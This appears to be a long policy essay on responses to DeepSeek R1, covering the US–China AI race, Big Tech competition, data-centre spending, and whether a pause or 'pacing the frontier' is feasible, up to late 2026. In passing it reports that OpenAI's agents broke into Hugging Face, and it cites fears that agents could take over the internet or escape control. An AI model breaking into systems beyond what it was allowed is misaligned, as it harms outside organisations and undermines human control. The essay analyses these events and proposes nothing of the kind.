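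Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, questioned the direction of American research. In a Project Syndicate column that the Taipei Times (2025) ran on 9 February, he cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies would spend about $1 trillion on AI in the coming years. He complained that nearly all the leading American companies were following the same plan of feeding more data and computing power into models that predict the next word. He called this "groupthink" and suspected that they were missing a more "pro-human direction", broadly meaning AI that helps people do their work better instead of replacing them.

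Acemoglu may be right about that, but DeepSeek is a strange example. Like its American rivals, it aims to build AGI and offers the same kind of chatbot. Acemoglu himself says that its approach is "broadly the same" and that all its basic methods came from the United States. He thought DeepSeek had relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, among other techniques, but OpenAI had already used it to train o1. R1 is evidence that American companies had been wasteful, but it is weak evidence on whether they were building the wrong thing. Cheaper chatbots could even make it easier for employers to replace people.

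Acemoglu and James Robinson have long argued that top-down control hampers innovation. Acemoglu thought DeepSeek's success was far from enough to refute this, especially since the company had developed without the government ties of most Chinese AI companies. He wondered whether its creativity would survive the attention. He was also much less impressed than Tufekci by what people were doing with R1. He told Bloomberg that those rushing to download it were mostly using it "as a toy", according to The Star's *Nobel winner says DeepSeek is ‘a toy’ for curious customers* (2025).

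### Competition at home

A third group of writers blamed the size and power of America's largest technology companies. Lina Khan had led the Federal Trade Commission, one of the country's two main competition authorities, under Biden. Her New York Times article of 4 February, *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* (Khan, 2025), called DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine". The giants had more money, computing power and data than anyone, and the government had banned sales of the best chips to their Chinese competitors, but DeepSeek had still challenged them cheaply. She thought they had spent years buying up rivals and protecting their positions when they should have been inventing things.

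Khan cited Boeing as a warning. Its reputation as a national champion, a company that a government favours because it represents the country abroad, probably helped it win approval to absorb its last American rival, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. She argued that the merger damaged Boeing's culture and contributed to its later safety problems. By contrast, she credited the antitrust cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft with helping Silicon Valley flourish.

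The main example closer to AI was Google, whose researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Khan wrote that the company made little use of it until researchers left for start-ups or founded their own. Tom Wheeler, who had predicted that people would use R1 as an excuse to drop oversight, wrote that Google's engineers had built a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT and that managers held it back. *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech* (2025), a Brookings reprint of his op-ed for Time, mentions the theory that the managers feared for Google's search business. Wheeler also pointed out that none of Beijing's own national champions, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, had built R1.

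David Dayen of the American Prospect was harsher. In the passage that The Flip Side quotes, he accused American AI companies of trying to seize every new technology and hold it "for ransom behind a high wall of market power". An anecdote in *China's AI, DeepSeek, could deep-six Silicon Valley* (Olson, 2025) gives this some support. At a private dinner in 2024, someone asked the head of a leading AI company whether he had a moat, meaning an advantage that keeps competitors out. He said yes, because nobody else had raised as many billions.

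The weakness in this argument is that language models were already one of the more competitive parts of the American technology industry. Several American companies were at the frontier, and two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, were start-ups. But both relied on the technology giants for money and computing power, so the concentration was mostly in the businesses that supplied them. The think tank Common Wealth later argued in *Heads I Win, Tails I Win* that competition among AI developers favours the American companies that dominate cloud computing. On that view, more developers like DeepSeek would benefit Amazon and Microsoft, which can charge people to run whichever model they choose.

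Dayen also praised China for relying on competition "rather than finance", though DeepSeek is an odd example of this because a hedge fund financed it. A column on the New Zealand site interest.co.nz made the better point that although Congress had failed for years to pass any significant law to rein in the technology giants, American policies meant to hold back China now seemed likely to give those companies a serious competitor.

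Wheeler thought competition had to be accompanied by enforceable safety standards, with audits at least as strict as those for financial companies. He warned that when more companies can build powerful AI, the risk of "existential harm" spreads as well. Tufekci, by contrast, had no patience for such fears. Wheeler did not explain how American auditors would inspect a developer in Hangzhou. They could audit an American company that sells access to a Chinese model, which would cover many of the model's business users, but not the people who download the weights and run them privately.

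Khan and Wheeler also wanted America to win the race with China, but they disagreed with the writers who wanted to go faster about which companies would achieve that. Khan wanted stronger competition because she thought weak competition left American industry "vulnerable to its Chinese rivals", and Wheeler promised continued American leadership.

### A market with no finish line

Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argued in a post on DeepSeek that AI is "not a race with a winner" because it has no finish line. It said the competitors are businesses, and the successful ones will be those that stay profitable for a long time in a worldwide market. In the group's view, Americans should not care whether the best model comes from Silicon Valley or Beijing unless they work for or own one of the companies involved, especially if anyone can use and modify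 the model.

The post described R1 as the latest failure of a policy that had already included action against Huawei, TikTok and the drone maker DJI. It questioned whether the United States could control the technical development of an economy almost as large as its own, and whether Americans benefited from making 17 per cent of the world's population poorer. It said fears that R1 was a Trojan horse for the Chinese state were ridiculous, since users could remove the model's censorship.

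A programmer can change the model, but most people used DeepSeek's own app and got the model as the company supplied it. David Strom of the conservative site Hot Air, also quoted by The Flip Side, didn't think DeepSeek would put American companies out of business. He worried that a cheap and competent Chinese chatbot would give Beijing more control over the information people see abroad. Consumers may reasonably care more about where a source of news comes from than where a toaster does.

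The larger gap in this argument concerns weapons. The Internet Governance Project treats AI as a product, and for most uses it is one. Bhide also called the blind pursuit of technological leadership "a foolish enterprise", because he thought a country benefits most by using good technology wherever it comes from. But he made an exception for military uses by hostile governments, which covers much of what worried Amodei.

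Acemoglu was more precise about the assumptions behind the race. He argued that treating AI as a zero-sum contest makes sense only for someone who believes both that AGI is coming and that the first country to build it will have a huge advantage, and he thought neither was certain. If China produced a model that made workers more productive or helped to manage energy better, Americans could benefit too. This is a good argument against treating all of AI as a race, though a government that thinks each assumption has even a moderate chance of being true would still want some insurance. Alvin Graylin later took a similar position for the Asia Society in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepted that the competition was real but questioned whether finishing first would give a country a permanent advantage.

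### Data-centre spending after R1

In the New York Times column excerpted by The Flip Side, David Wallace-Wells described American companies as gambling that the returns from having the very best AI would be large enough to justify using any amount of energy, water, intellectual property and cash. R1 made returns that large look doubtful. S&P Global (2025) raised a similar doubt in February, suggesting that many planned data centres might be unnecessary. An article on Common Dreams cited a Bloomberg report that energy companies across America had been counting on an AI boom to increase demand for power.

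Altman replied that computing power was "more important now than ever before" for OpenAI's mission, as quoted in *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (2025). Latitude Media pointed out that companies still needed many chips to run models as well as to train them. According to a later Brookings article on energy, within six months the big companies had recommitted to their data centres and Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their losses.

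Anyone who expected R1 to make American companies build less was wrong, as their spending has since grown greatly. By the end of October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending for the year, which pays for long-lasting things such as buildings and chips. That was up from about $640 billion in January, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the three months to July and $115.8 billion in the three months to October, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*.

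These spending figures don't show whether the companies were wise to build so much. They would look the same in the middle of a boom that later ended badly. Nvidia's revenue isn't independent confirmation either, because a large part of it is the same money. When Microsoft buys chips, the purchase counts as both Microsoft's capital spending and Nvidia's sales.

Spending can also stay high because companies fear running short of capacity. S&P Global observed that the largest ones seemed to prefer building too much to having too little. That can be sensible for each company and still leave the industry with too many data centres. Wallace-Wells was also asking mainly about data centres for training, while the spending totals combine training with running models for customers, so he could be right about training even if every new data centre is busy.

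Sales to customers are better evidence of demand. Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong growth in their cloud businesses in October 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Amazon's cloud sales rose 39 per cent to $46 billion in the quarter. These results show that the demand is real, but the companies' finances are also under strain. The figures below cover the four companies together and come from the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

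| January to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $401.7 billion | $498.0 billion |
| Capital spending | $257.4 billion | $496.7 billion |
| Left over | $144.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that four tech giants lost almost $900 billion of market value after announcing their results. That is more than Nvidia alone lost on the day of the DeepSeek panic. Alphabet fell furthest, partly because its search business was slowing and its AI answers earned less from advertising than ordinary search links. Meta planned to raise $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, so chip sellers are helping a customer pay for their chips. Investors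 could be wrong about this, as many who sold Nvidia in January 2025 were.

By a rough calculation, if the four companies want a return of 10 per cent a year on $730 billion and what they buy lasts five years, they would need about $193 billion of extra cash in each of those years to pay for 2026 alone. The figure falls to about $119 billion if the purchases last ten years, which buildings will but chips probably won't. Amazon's whole cloud business had sales, before costs, at an annual rate of $184 billion in the third quarter. The four companies' cash from operations rose by $96 billion in nine months. That would cover much of the amount needed if most of it came from AI, but their combined accounts don't show how much did.

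The answer also depends on how long customers will pay extra for the best model. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, argued soon after R1 that cheaper AI could increase demand for computing and still reduce profits, because followers copy the leaders so quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5 within months and with far less computing, fits his argument. If such models keep appearing, American companies will have only a few months to charge a premium for each new model before a free one does nearly as well, though data centre owners could still make money by running the free one.

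## Whether a close Chinese rival rules out a pause

A lead of a few months also limits how long American companies could slow down for safety before a Chinese company caught up. Some writers concluded from R1 that America should not slow down at all. Noah Smith, who writes an economics newsletter, made this argument around the end of January 2025. He was calmer about R1 than most commentators, thought DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with earlier trends, and supported the export controls. But he also thought R1 meant that any attempt to make AI safer by slowing progress in the United States would fail.

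### Smith's argument against going slow

Smith noted that a hedge fund's offshoot had built a model almost as good as the best American ones. He inferred that talent, data and algorithms would not protect the leading companies for long, since any well-funded group could find or copy what it needed. Some of those groups would be in China, where American safety laws do not apply, and he thought Beijing was unlikely to pass similar ones. He concluded that if Washington slowed American companies down, Chinese companies would take the lead, and the future of the technology would belong to the Chinese Communist Party.

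He had in mind Biden's executive order, which required tests and reports, and a California bill that would have made companies liable if their AI caused a major disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Smith said both policies would slow companies by raising their costs, and that liability would do so more than reporting. He still wanted safety work that would not hold American companies back, such as government-funded research on alignment.

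This groups a pause, which stops work for months, with reporting rules, which require companies to provide documents. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, complained that same week about people who confuse a pause with any regulation of AI. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, looks at what the best-known state bills require. The California and New York bills that followed, for example, require the biggest companies to publish the document that sets out what their models may and may not do. Complying takes a company little time, as with Biden's order, so Smith's argument is much stronger against a long pause than against rules like these.

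### What Washington can slow down

Smith wrote that the American government can only slow down American models. His support for export controls contradicts this, because they are meant to slow down Chinese models. He quoted Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as saying that his company needed four times the computing power to match the best results. Training was less efficient, which doubled the requirement, he said, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. If the controls work as well as Smith believed, Washington could slow both countries by regulating American companies and denying chips to Chinese ones.

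China might also restrain itself. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared a set of Chinese AI safety commitments with those that companies from several countries made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and found them strikingly similar. Both commit companies to red-teaming for severe threats, openness about what their models can do, and staff responsible for security. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek signed the Chinese ones, which also cover research on loss of control. Mowshowitz called this a very good sign that agreement was possible, though he added that promises are easy to make and that these have no legal force.

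None of this is evidence that China would slow down. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania was puzzled that it hadn't already. The Chinese state readily suppresses things it considers harmful, including smoking and dancing in a video game trailer, so it can hardly object to regulation on principle. Chinese leaders may not believe the warnings, in which case persuading them matters more than catching them cheating.

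### Pausing alone and pausing together

Smith's argument is about a pause by one country. It is weak against a joint pause, because neither side would give up its position as long as both kept to the terms. The two kinds of pause also affect different dangers.

| Danger | The US pauses alone | Both countries pause |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of an American system | Lower | Lower |
| People lose control of a Chinese system | Much the same | Lower |
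| China gains a military advantage | Higher once the American lead has gone | Much the same, if neither cheats |
| Criminals misuse models already published | Much the same | Much the same |

The claim that an American pause would not reduce the danger therefore leaves out the danger from American systems. Suppose each country builds one system, a rushed system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful one has a 5 per cent chance, and the risks are independent. If both countries rush, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 per cent. If both take care, it falls to just under 10 per cent, and if only America does, it falls to 14.5 per cent, about half the reduction.

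The result is different if only the first very powerful system matters, because it would prevent or control all later ones. Taking care then cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 5 only if America still finishes first. If a rushed Chinese system arrives earlier, the risk is 10 per cent again and China has the power. A close rival is then a good reason to keep any American delay short.

Smith himself doubted that finishing first would be so decisive. He dismissed the idea that the arrival of superintelligence would lead straight to a cyberwar as science fiction. The United States had nuclear weapons four years before the Soviet Union and did not use them to destroy it, and he expected a lead in AI to pass the same way. He was also unsure how useful language models would be to an army. If a lead of months or even years changes so little, the United States would lose little by giving up a few months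 of it for safety. He could reply that he trusts Washington with a lead but not Beijing, and he did want America to keep its military edge for another decade. That is a reason to avoid falling far behind, but it doesn't rule out a short delay.

### How a lead buys time

A company that is ahead can delay its next model and use the time to test the current one, study how it works, correct faults in its training, and protect it from theft. Amodei had this in mind when he told ChinaTalk that America might use part of a long lead to work on safety. A company with a two-month lead would have to do the same work in two months or risk losing its lead.

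Slowing down for longer, rather than stopping, does not avoid this limit. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese companies keep up their present speed. If the Americans stop completely, the Chinese catch up in six months. If the Americans go at half speed, the Chinese catch up in a year, during which the Americans make six months' worth of progress. In both cases, the Americans gain six months for safety work.

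But Chinese companies might not keep up their present speed, because some of their progress comes from following American work. In his roundup, Mowshowitz cited a Chinese view that a chaser needs only a tenth of the pioneer's computing power. If the pioneer stops, the chaser loses part of that advantage. If Chinese progress fell by half as much as American progress, American companies could stop for a year before losing their six-month lead. More generally, they could stop for *L*/(1 − *k*) months before losing a lead of *L* months, where *k* is the share of an American slowdown that carries over to China.

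Nobody has measured *k*, and R1 gives mixed evidence about it. DeepSeek released the model after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, and its engineers may have learned from that. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The share would also shrink as China caught up, because China would have less left to copy.

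The best time to use a lead for a pause is probably late, when models are more capable. Safety researchers can learn more from a model that lies or breaks into computers than from one too weak to do either, and better AI tools help them work faster. But the lead may be gone by then.

### Open weights and a later pause

Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, people everywhere would still have had the model, and could have kept improving on it, even if the two governments had agreed the following week to stop training larger ones. Some of that work would be too small for a pause on the largest training runs to cover. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples for its distilled models, but Alex Dimakis, a computer scientist, reported beating an early version of o1 with only 17,000.

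Governments could still make published models harder to use. Mowshowitz did not want them to restrict R1, but he considered what would happen if they ever tried. One person he quoted argued that if hosting a 70-billion-parameter model were illegal, almost every individual, company and research laboratory would stop. Mowshowitz thought such a ban would make a large practical difference but would not stop determined people, or a model capable enough to go where people told it not to.

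A pause can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation only if it begins before anyone publishes a model with that ability. Chinese companies now publish most of the leading open models, so an American pause alone cannot stop such an ability from spreading. Smith thought openness would also help China win, because open research moves faster than closed research. But although publishing attracts help, it also gives away a lead. If Chinese companies moved ahead and kept publishing everything, American companies could copy them, just as DeepSeek had copied American work.

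DeepSeek might also stop publishing. In November 2024 Liang said the company would not become closed-source, because having a strong technical ecosystem first was more important. Mowshowitz thought the word "first" left room for a change once that ecosystem existed. He asked R1 to translate and interpret the original Chinese, and its output described the statement as a long-term commitment. Either way, we don't know what Beijing would allow if a future model could help someone attack Chinese infrastructure.

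### Did R1 make caution more urgent?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and believes AI could kill everyone, thought the greatest danger from R1 was the American reaction. He feared that the United States would race to "beat China" and decide it could not take the time to make its systems safe, or even press laboratories to abandon the safety work they did privately. He compared this to the missile gap, the Cold War panic over a Soviet lead that did not exist.

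Sam Altman congratulated DeepSeek and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", which Mowshowitz took to mean going faster with fewer precautions. Altman may only have moved some launch dates, but his remark shows how quickly a close rival can affect a company's schedule.

Mowshowitz was just as hostile to people who wanted to drop the chip controls or publish America's best models. He wanted to keep the advantage in computing and recruit Chinese engineers through immigration. He agreed with Smith about chips but not about their purpose, because he thought America needed its lead so that it would not have to rush. He also argued that alignment work helps a country win, since nobody can sensibly give the most valuable jobs to a system they cannot trust. This is true of jobs where customers notice failures, but a company can still make money from a model whose worst faults appear only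 later.

Others at the time also thought R1 made it more urgent to steer AI well. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, was unnerved to see people take the model as a sign that progress was not real. He expected competition to speed up progress and thought dealing with the consequences was now more pressing. Stephen McAleer of OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek adopt a formal safety framework and offered to help write it. But R1 also made caution easier to argue against, because a politician could now point to a specific Chinese model when asked why American companies should not wait.

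### The employees' letter of July 2026

Employees of the leading AI companies tried to answer that reply in *Pacing the Frontier*, a short open letter published on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted the text when it had 1,224 signatures. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

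The letter says that each company "and country" is under pressure not to slow down alone, though it does not name China. The signatories therefore accepted much of Smith's argument against a unilateral slowdown and asked for the means to make a joint one possible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American laboratories and officials feared this same loss of the frontier to China.

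One signatory was Dean Ball, who had written in 2025 that neither o1 nor R1 was truly dangerous and had since joined OpenAI. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be "negligent" not to plan how to carry one out. According to a rough count that Mowshowitz reprinted, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of employees at Anthropic and 3 per cent at OpenAI, though they included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive.

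The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" This would be a good objection if the insiders' letter had asked American laboratories to act alone. The letter's difficulty was that the tools for slowing AI did not exist, and that China would have to agree to use them.

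Some policy groups suggested how to begin. The Institute for Progress wanted the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. The Center for American Progress did not expect a treaty, but thought the two governments should first tell each other what worried them about losing control of AI, then discuss steps to moderate the pace of its development. Smith's newsletter also published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that year, which included more openness about how far companies had automated their research. Publishing them does not show that Smith had changed his mind about slowing down.

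### Amodei's plan and the size of the lead

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He was alarmed by recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI, and by the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe.

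He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, whereas the models of 2026 were an "almost endless gold mine" for such research. This is a reasonable defence of waiting, though people who called for a pause in 2023 could reply that they also wanted time to write rules and prepare institutions, which could be done without misbehaving models to study.

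Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei's plan would let democracies slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. If democracies slowed more, Chinese projects could pull ahead, and Amodei expected those projects to take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If the projects avoided disaster, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

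Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Most of the 2026 estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind. If those estimates reflect the real lead, democracies could not gain even one year on their own unless their slowdown also slowed China by a third to two-thirds as much. American companies may have stronger unreleased models, which would make the lead longer than it looks. Otherwise, Amodei needs an agreement with China or a wider gap, and he asked for both. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he wanted Washington to refuse China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres.

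These requests make an agreement harder to get. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reported, and said Amodei's real aim was to hold China back. China is unlikely to welcome a plan in which America slows down only as far as it can without losing its lead. America could use the controls in a negotiation by offering to relax them in return for verified limits, but Amodei wanted to keep them.

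The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* made a related criticism. It describes four levels of cooperation in Amodei's essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. As a precedent for limiting AI self-improvement, Amodei cited SALT, the Cold War talks that capped missiles. It is as awkward a precedent as New START, because outsiders cannot measure what happens inside a data centre. The column also draws on a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome of the model, the leader pauses while the other player sprints to catch up. The column says the way out is for the player behind to become more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply does not achieve this. The column may be right about how to get China to stop, but chip controls could still protect a short American pause if they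 kept China from catching up before the pause ended.

Bauschard mainly complained that Amodei never explained how a lead in models becomes military domination, which also depends on factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers. This is a fair point about drones, which have to be manufactured. He also accused Amodei of assuming that AI would obey the Chinese state while warning that it might escape human control in America. That is unfair, because the passage he quotes considers both possibilities for China. He made a more serious warning that an overwhelming American lead might provoke China to act against Taiwan or American laboratories, which is close to Hendrycks and Schmidt's reasoning about sabotage.

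### Trump's answer

President Trump rejected the slowdown on 14 September. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the risks and that America was leading China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an article for the British site UnHerd.

Smith had argued in 2025 that America could not slow down because China was close, whereas Trump now argued that America should not slow down because it was ahead. If both a narrow lead and a comfortable one rule out delay, the decision does not really depend on the size of the lead. *America First*, a newsletter article about the employees' letter, drew the opposite conclusion from American strength. It argued that only one country could produce a frontier model and asked whether the United States could therefore set the pace of progress alone.

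Trump's government had also delayed some American models. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems, and that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. China did not take the lead in those weeks. This suggests that the United States can briefly delay a model's release without losing its lead, but it is weak evidence about a long pause, because withholding a model from customers is different from halting research.

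### What changed in Amodei's position

Amodei's view of China changed much less than his view of the pace of AI development. In January 2025 he wanted chip controls so that only America and its allies would have the most powerful AI. At Davos a year later, he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were open to slowing down somewhat if Chinese companies would agree, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, again emphasized the lead, writing that democracies had a large advantage in computing power and that their main task was to avoid squandering it.

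By September 2026, Amodei wanted to use some of that lead to slow down. He had raised the idea in his February 2025 interview, but as something America might do if it were two years ahead. The measured lead was much smaller in 2026, but he proposed slowing down anyway because recent events had convinced him that the danger from American systems was close. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wanted laws to require outside testing and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wanted Washington to work with China on safety while "holding the line" on export controls.

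Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic builds ever more powerful systems to set a good example, which pushes its competitors to build them too. Amodei admits that a company can set a good example without being the leader, although he thinks it works less well. This admission weakens his reason for keeping Anthropic ahead of other American companies, but not his reason for keeping America ahead of China.

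## Whether opinion writing changed in January 2025

Opinion writers called for a pause in 2023, and in early 2025 many of them wrote about beating China. This does not by itself show that R1 moved their attention from misalignment and pauses to the race. The table lists the main responses to R1, in rough order of publication. "Misalignment" includes any discussion of AI escaping human control, and "pause" includes a slowdown or a truce. "Not established" marks pieces whose full text has not been checked for either subject.

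| Author | Outlet | Date (2025) | Lesson drawn | Misalignment or a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial board | The New York Sun | Late January | Reappraise trade with China | Not established |
| Editorial board | Wall Street Journal | Late January | Regulate less, avoid industrial policy | Not established |
| Shapiro | Townhall | Late January | Free American innovators, drop chip tariffs | Not established |
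| Cain | The Free Press | Early 2025 | Advanced AI is now within anyone's reach | Not established |
| Ball | Lawfare | January | Keep chip controls, avoid a patchwork of state laws | Not established |
| Bhide | Project Syndicate | January | Use good technology wherever it comes from | Not established |
| Amodei | His own site | 29 January | Tighten chip controls | No misalignment; pause not established |
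| Villasenor | Brookings | 29 January | Chip controls may speed China up | Not established |
| Mowshowitz | His newsletter | Late January | The American reaction is the main danger | Both |
| Editorial board | Bloomberg | 30 January | Keep the chip curbs | Not established |
| Rampell | The Free Press | 31 January | Embrace open models and light rules | Neither |
| Zakaria | Washington Post | 31 January | Openness and constraints help innovation | Not established |
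| Wheeler | Time | 31 January | Promote competition, with safety standards | Not established |
| Smith | Noahpinion | End of January | Slowing America for safety cannot work | Both |
| Malik | Observer | 2 February | AI has lost its mystique | Neither |
| Khan | New York Times | 4 February | Stop protecting the technology giants | Not established |
| Tufekci | New York Times | 5 February | Containment has failed, so prepare | Misalignment, to dismiss it |
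| Acemoglu | Project Syndicate | February | American AI suffers from groupthink | Not established |
| Trent | The Nation | Early 2025 | Rebuild industry under a national plan | Not established |
| Dunn | New Statesman | Early 2025 | Doubt the story behind technology shares | Not established |
| Goldstein and Salib | Lawfare | March and April | Seek a truce and a joint laboratory | Both |
| Hendrycks and Schmidt | Time | March | Deter superintelligence by threat of sabotage | Misalignment; pause not established |
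| Academic columnist | Prospect | 25 March | No country can go it alone | Not established |
| Friedman | New York Times | 2 April | Bring Chinese technology to American factories | Not established |

Five of the 24 entries mention misalignment, three do not, and the other 16 are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 21 to 88 per cent.

Even with its gaps filled, this hand-picked list would not be evidence of a trend. Every piece was included because it discusses a Chinese model, so China was almost certain to come up. A column about misalignment that ignored DeepSeek would have been left out. There is also no comparable list from 2024.

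Some of these writers, and two more in *Fareed's Global Briefing, January 31, 2025* (2025), were interested in neither the race nor misalignment. The Economist thought DeepSeek had produced "far more winners than losers", including Apple, which had not spent billions on AI, and smaller laboratories such as France's Mistral. Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg had little sympathy for Silicon Valley. A serious count would need a category for business columns, or it would overstate the importance of the contest between race and safety.

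### What researchers have counted

News coverage of Chinese technology was becoming more nationalistic well before R1. Xie and Jiang (2025), in *Digital technology races between China and the US*, examined 2,106 New York Times and Wall Street Journal reports on Chinese digital technology, using both topic counts and close reading. They found that "techno-nationalism" (broadly, treating technology as a source of national power) became more common between 2016 and 2023.

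That is useful evidence of an earlier shift, but it covers far more than AI. Every report in the sample was about China, so the sample also can't show whether newspapers wrote about the race more often than about misalignment.

Researchers had been studying the framing of AI as a race for years before DeepSeek was widely known. *Mainframes*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a method for tracking whether writers present AI as a competition. It draws on more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters and other outlets from 2012 to 2019. In 2022 Nguyen and Hekman compared how the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post portrayed the contest for leadership in AI, examining the "arms race" frame in 3,055 texts. Both studies predate 2025, so they can't show whether opinion writing changed that January.

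Another group of researchers compared Chinese and Western coverage of DeepSeek itself. They chose 27 English-language articles, 14 from Chinese outlets and 13 from Western ones, and used a program to label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

| Sentences | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese outlets (490) | 18% | 65% | 17% |
| Western outlets (549) | 8% | 66% | 27% |

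The Western articles were more negative, with more about market disruption, security and geopolitical tension. The researchers found the difference statistically significant but small. Their test may overstate the significance, because it treated 1,039 sentences as separate observations, and sentences from the same article tend to have a similar tone. With 27 articles, two or three unusually negative ones could change the result considerably. Tone is also a poor guide to subject, since a negative sentence might be about Chinese spying, Nvidia's shares or misalignment.

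The Columbia Journalism Review addressed the subject more directly in March 2025. It observed that many responses to DeepSeek, including Andreessen's Sputnik post, treated the news as a worrying sign of Chinese competition, and that much of the media coverage did the same, viewing the story "through a geopolitical lens". This is the magazine's informed impression, and it gave no figures.

CJR's interview with Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, suggests a reason columnists treated R1 as part of a race between the United States and China. Chinese founders avoid foreign reporters because they fear that whatever they say will become part of a story about the two countries. Foreign outlets struggle to get journalists' visas, and Chinese citizens usually cannot work as foreign correspondents inside China. Zhou read DeepSeek researchers' posts on X and found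 that they were proud of a scientific result and keen to discuss it with American colleagues. Columnists who never heard from these researchers had to rely on American investors and officials, many of whom were already talking about a race.

All this research is mainly about news, so it provides little evidence about columnists. A newspaper's reporters may write about chip exports every day while its columnists write about something else.

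### Race arguments before R1

The argument that America must beat China at AI was at least seven years old when DeepSeek released R1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that if America restricted work in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI.

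People had also used the race with China to argue against the warnings of 2023. In June of that year, within days of the one-sentence statement on extinction, Marc Andreessen published an essay that called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In 2024 his firm paid for a website that opposed California's AI safety bill and claimed it would "let China take the lead on AI". Noahpinion made a similar argument after R1, but this lobbying campaign had used it at least four months earlier.

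In an essay that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets much more closely.

The change is clearest among people who had signed the extinction statement. In a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024, Altman described the future of AI as a choice between a democratic version led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. Amodei proposed in an essay that October that allied democracies build AI quickly while denying their rivals the best chips. In early January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for stronger chip controls in the Wall Street Journal. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules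 are working* mentions that op-ed in its report on Amodei's later essay about R1.

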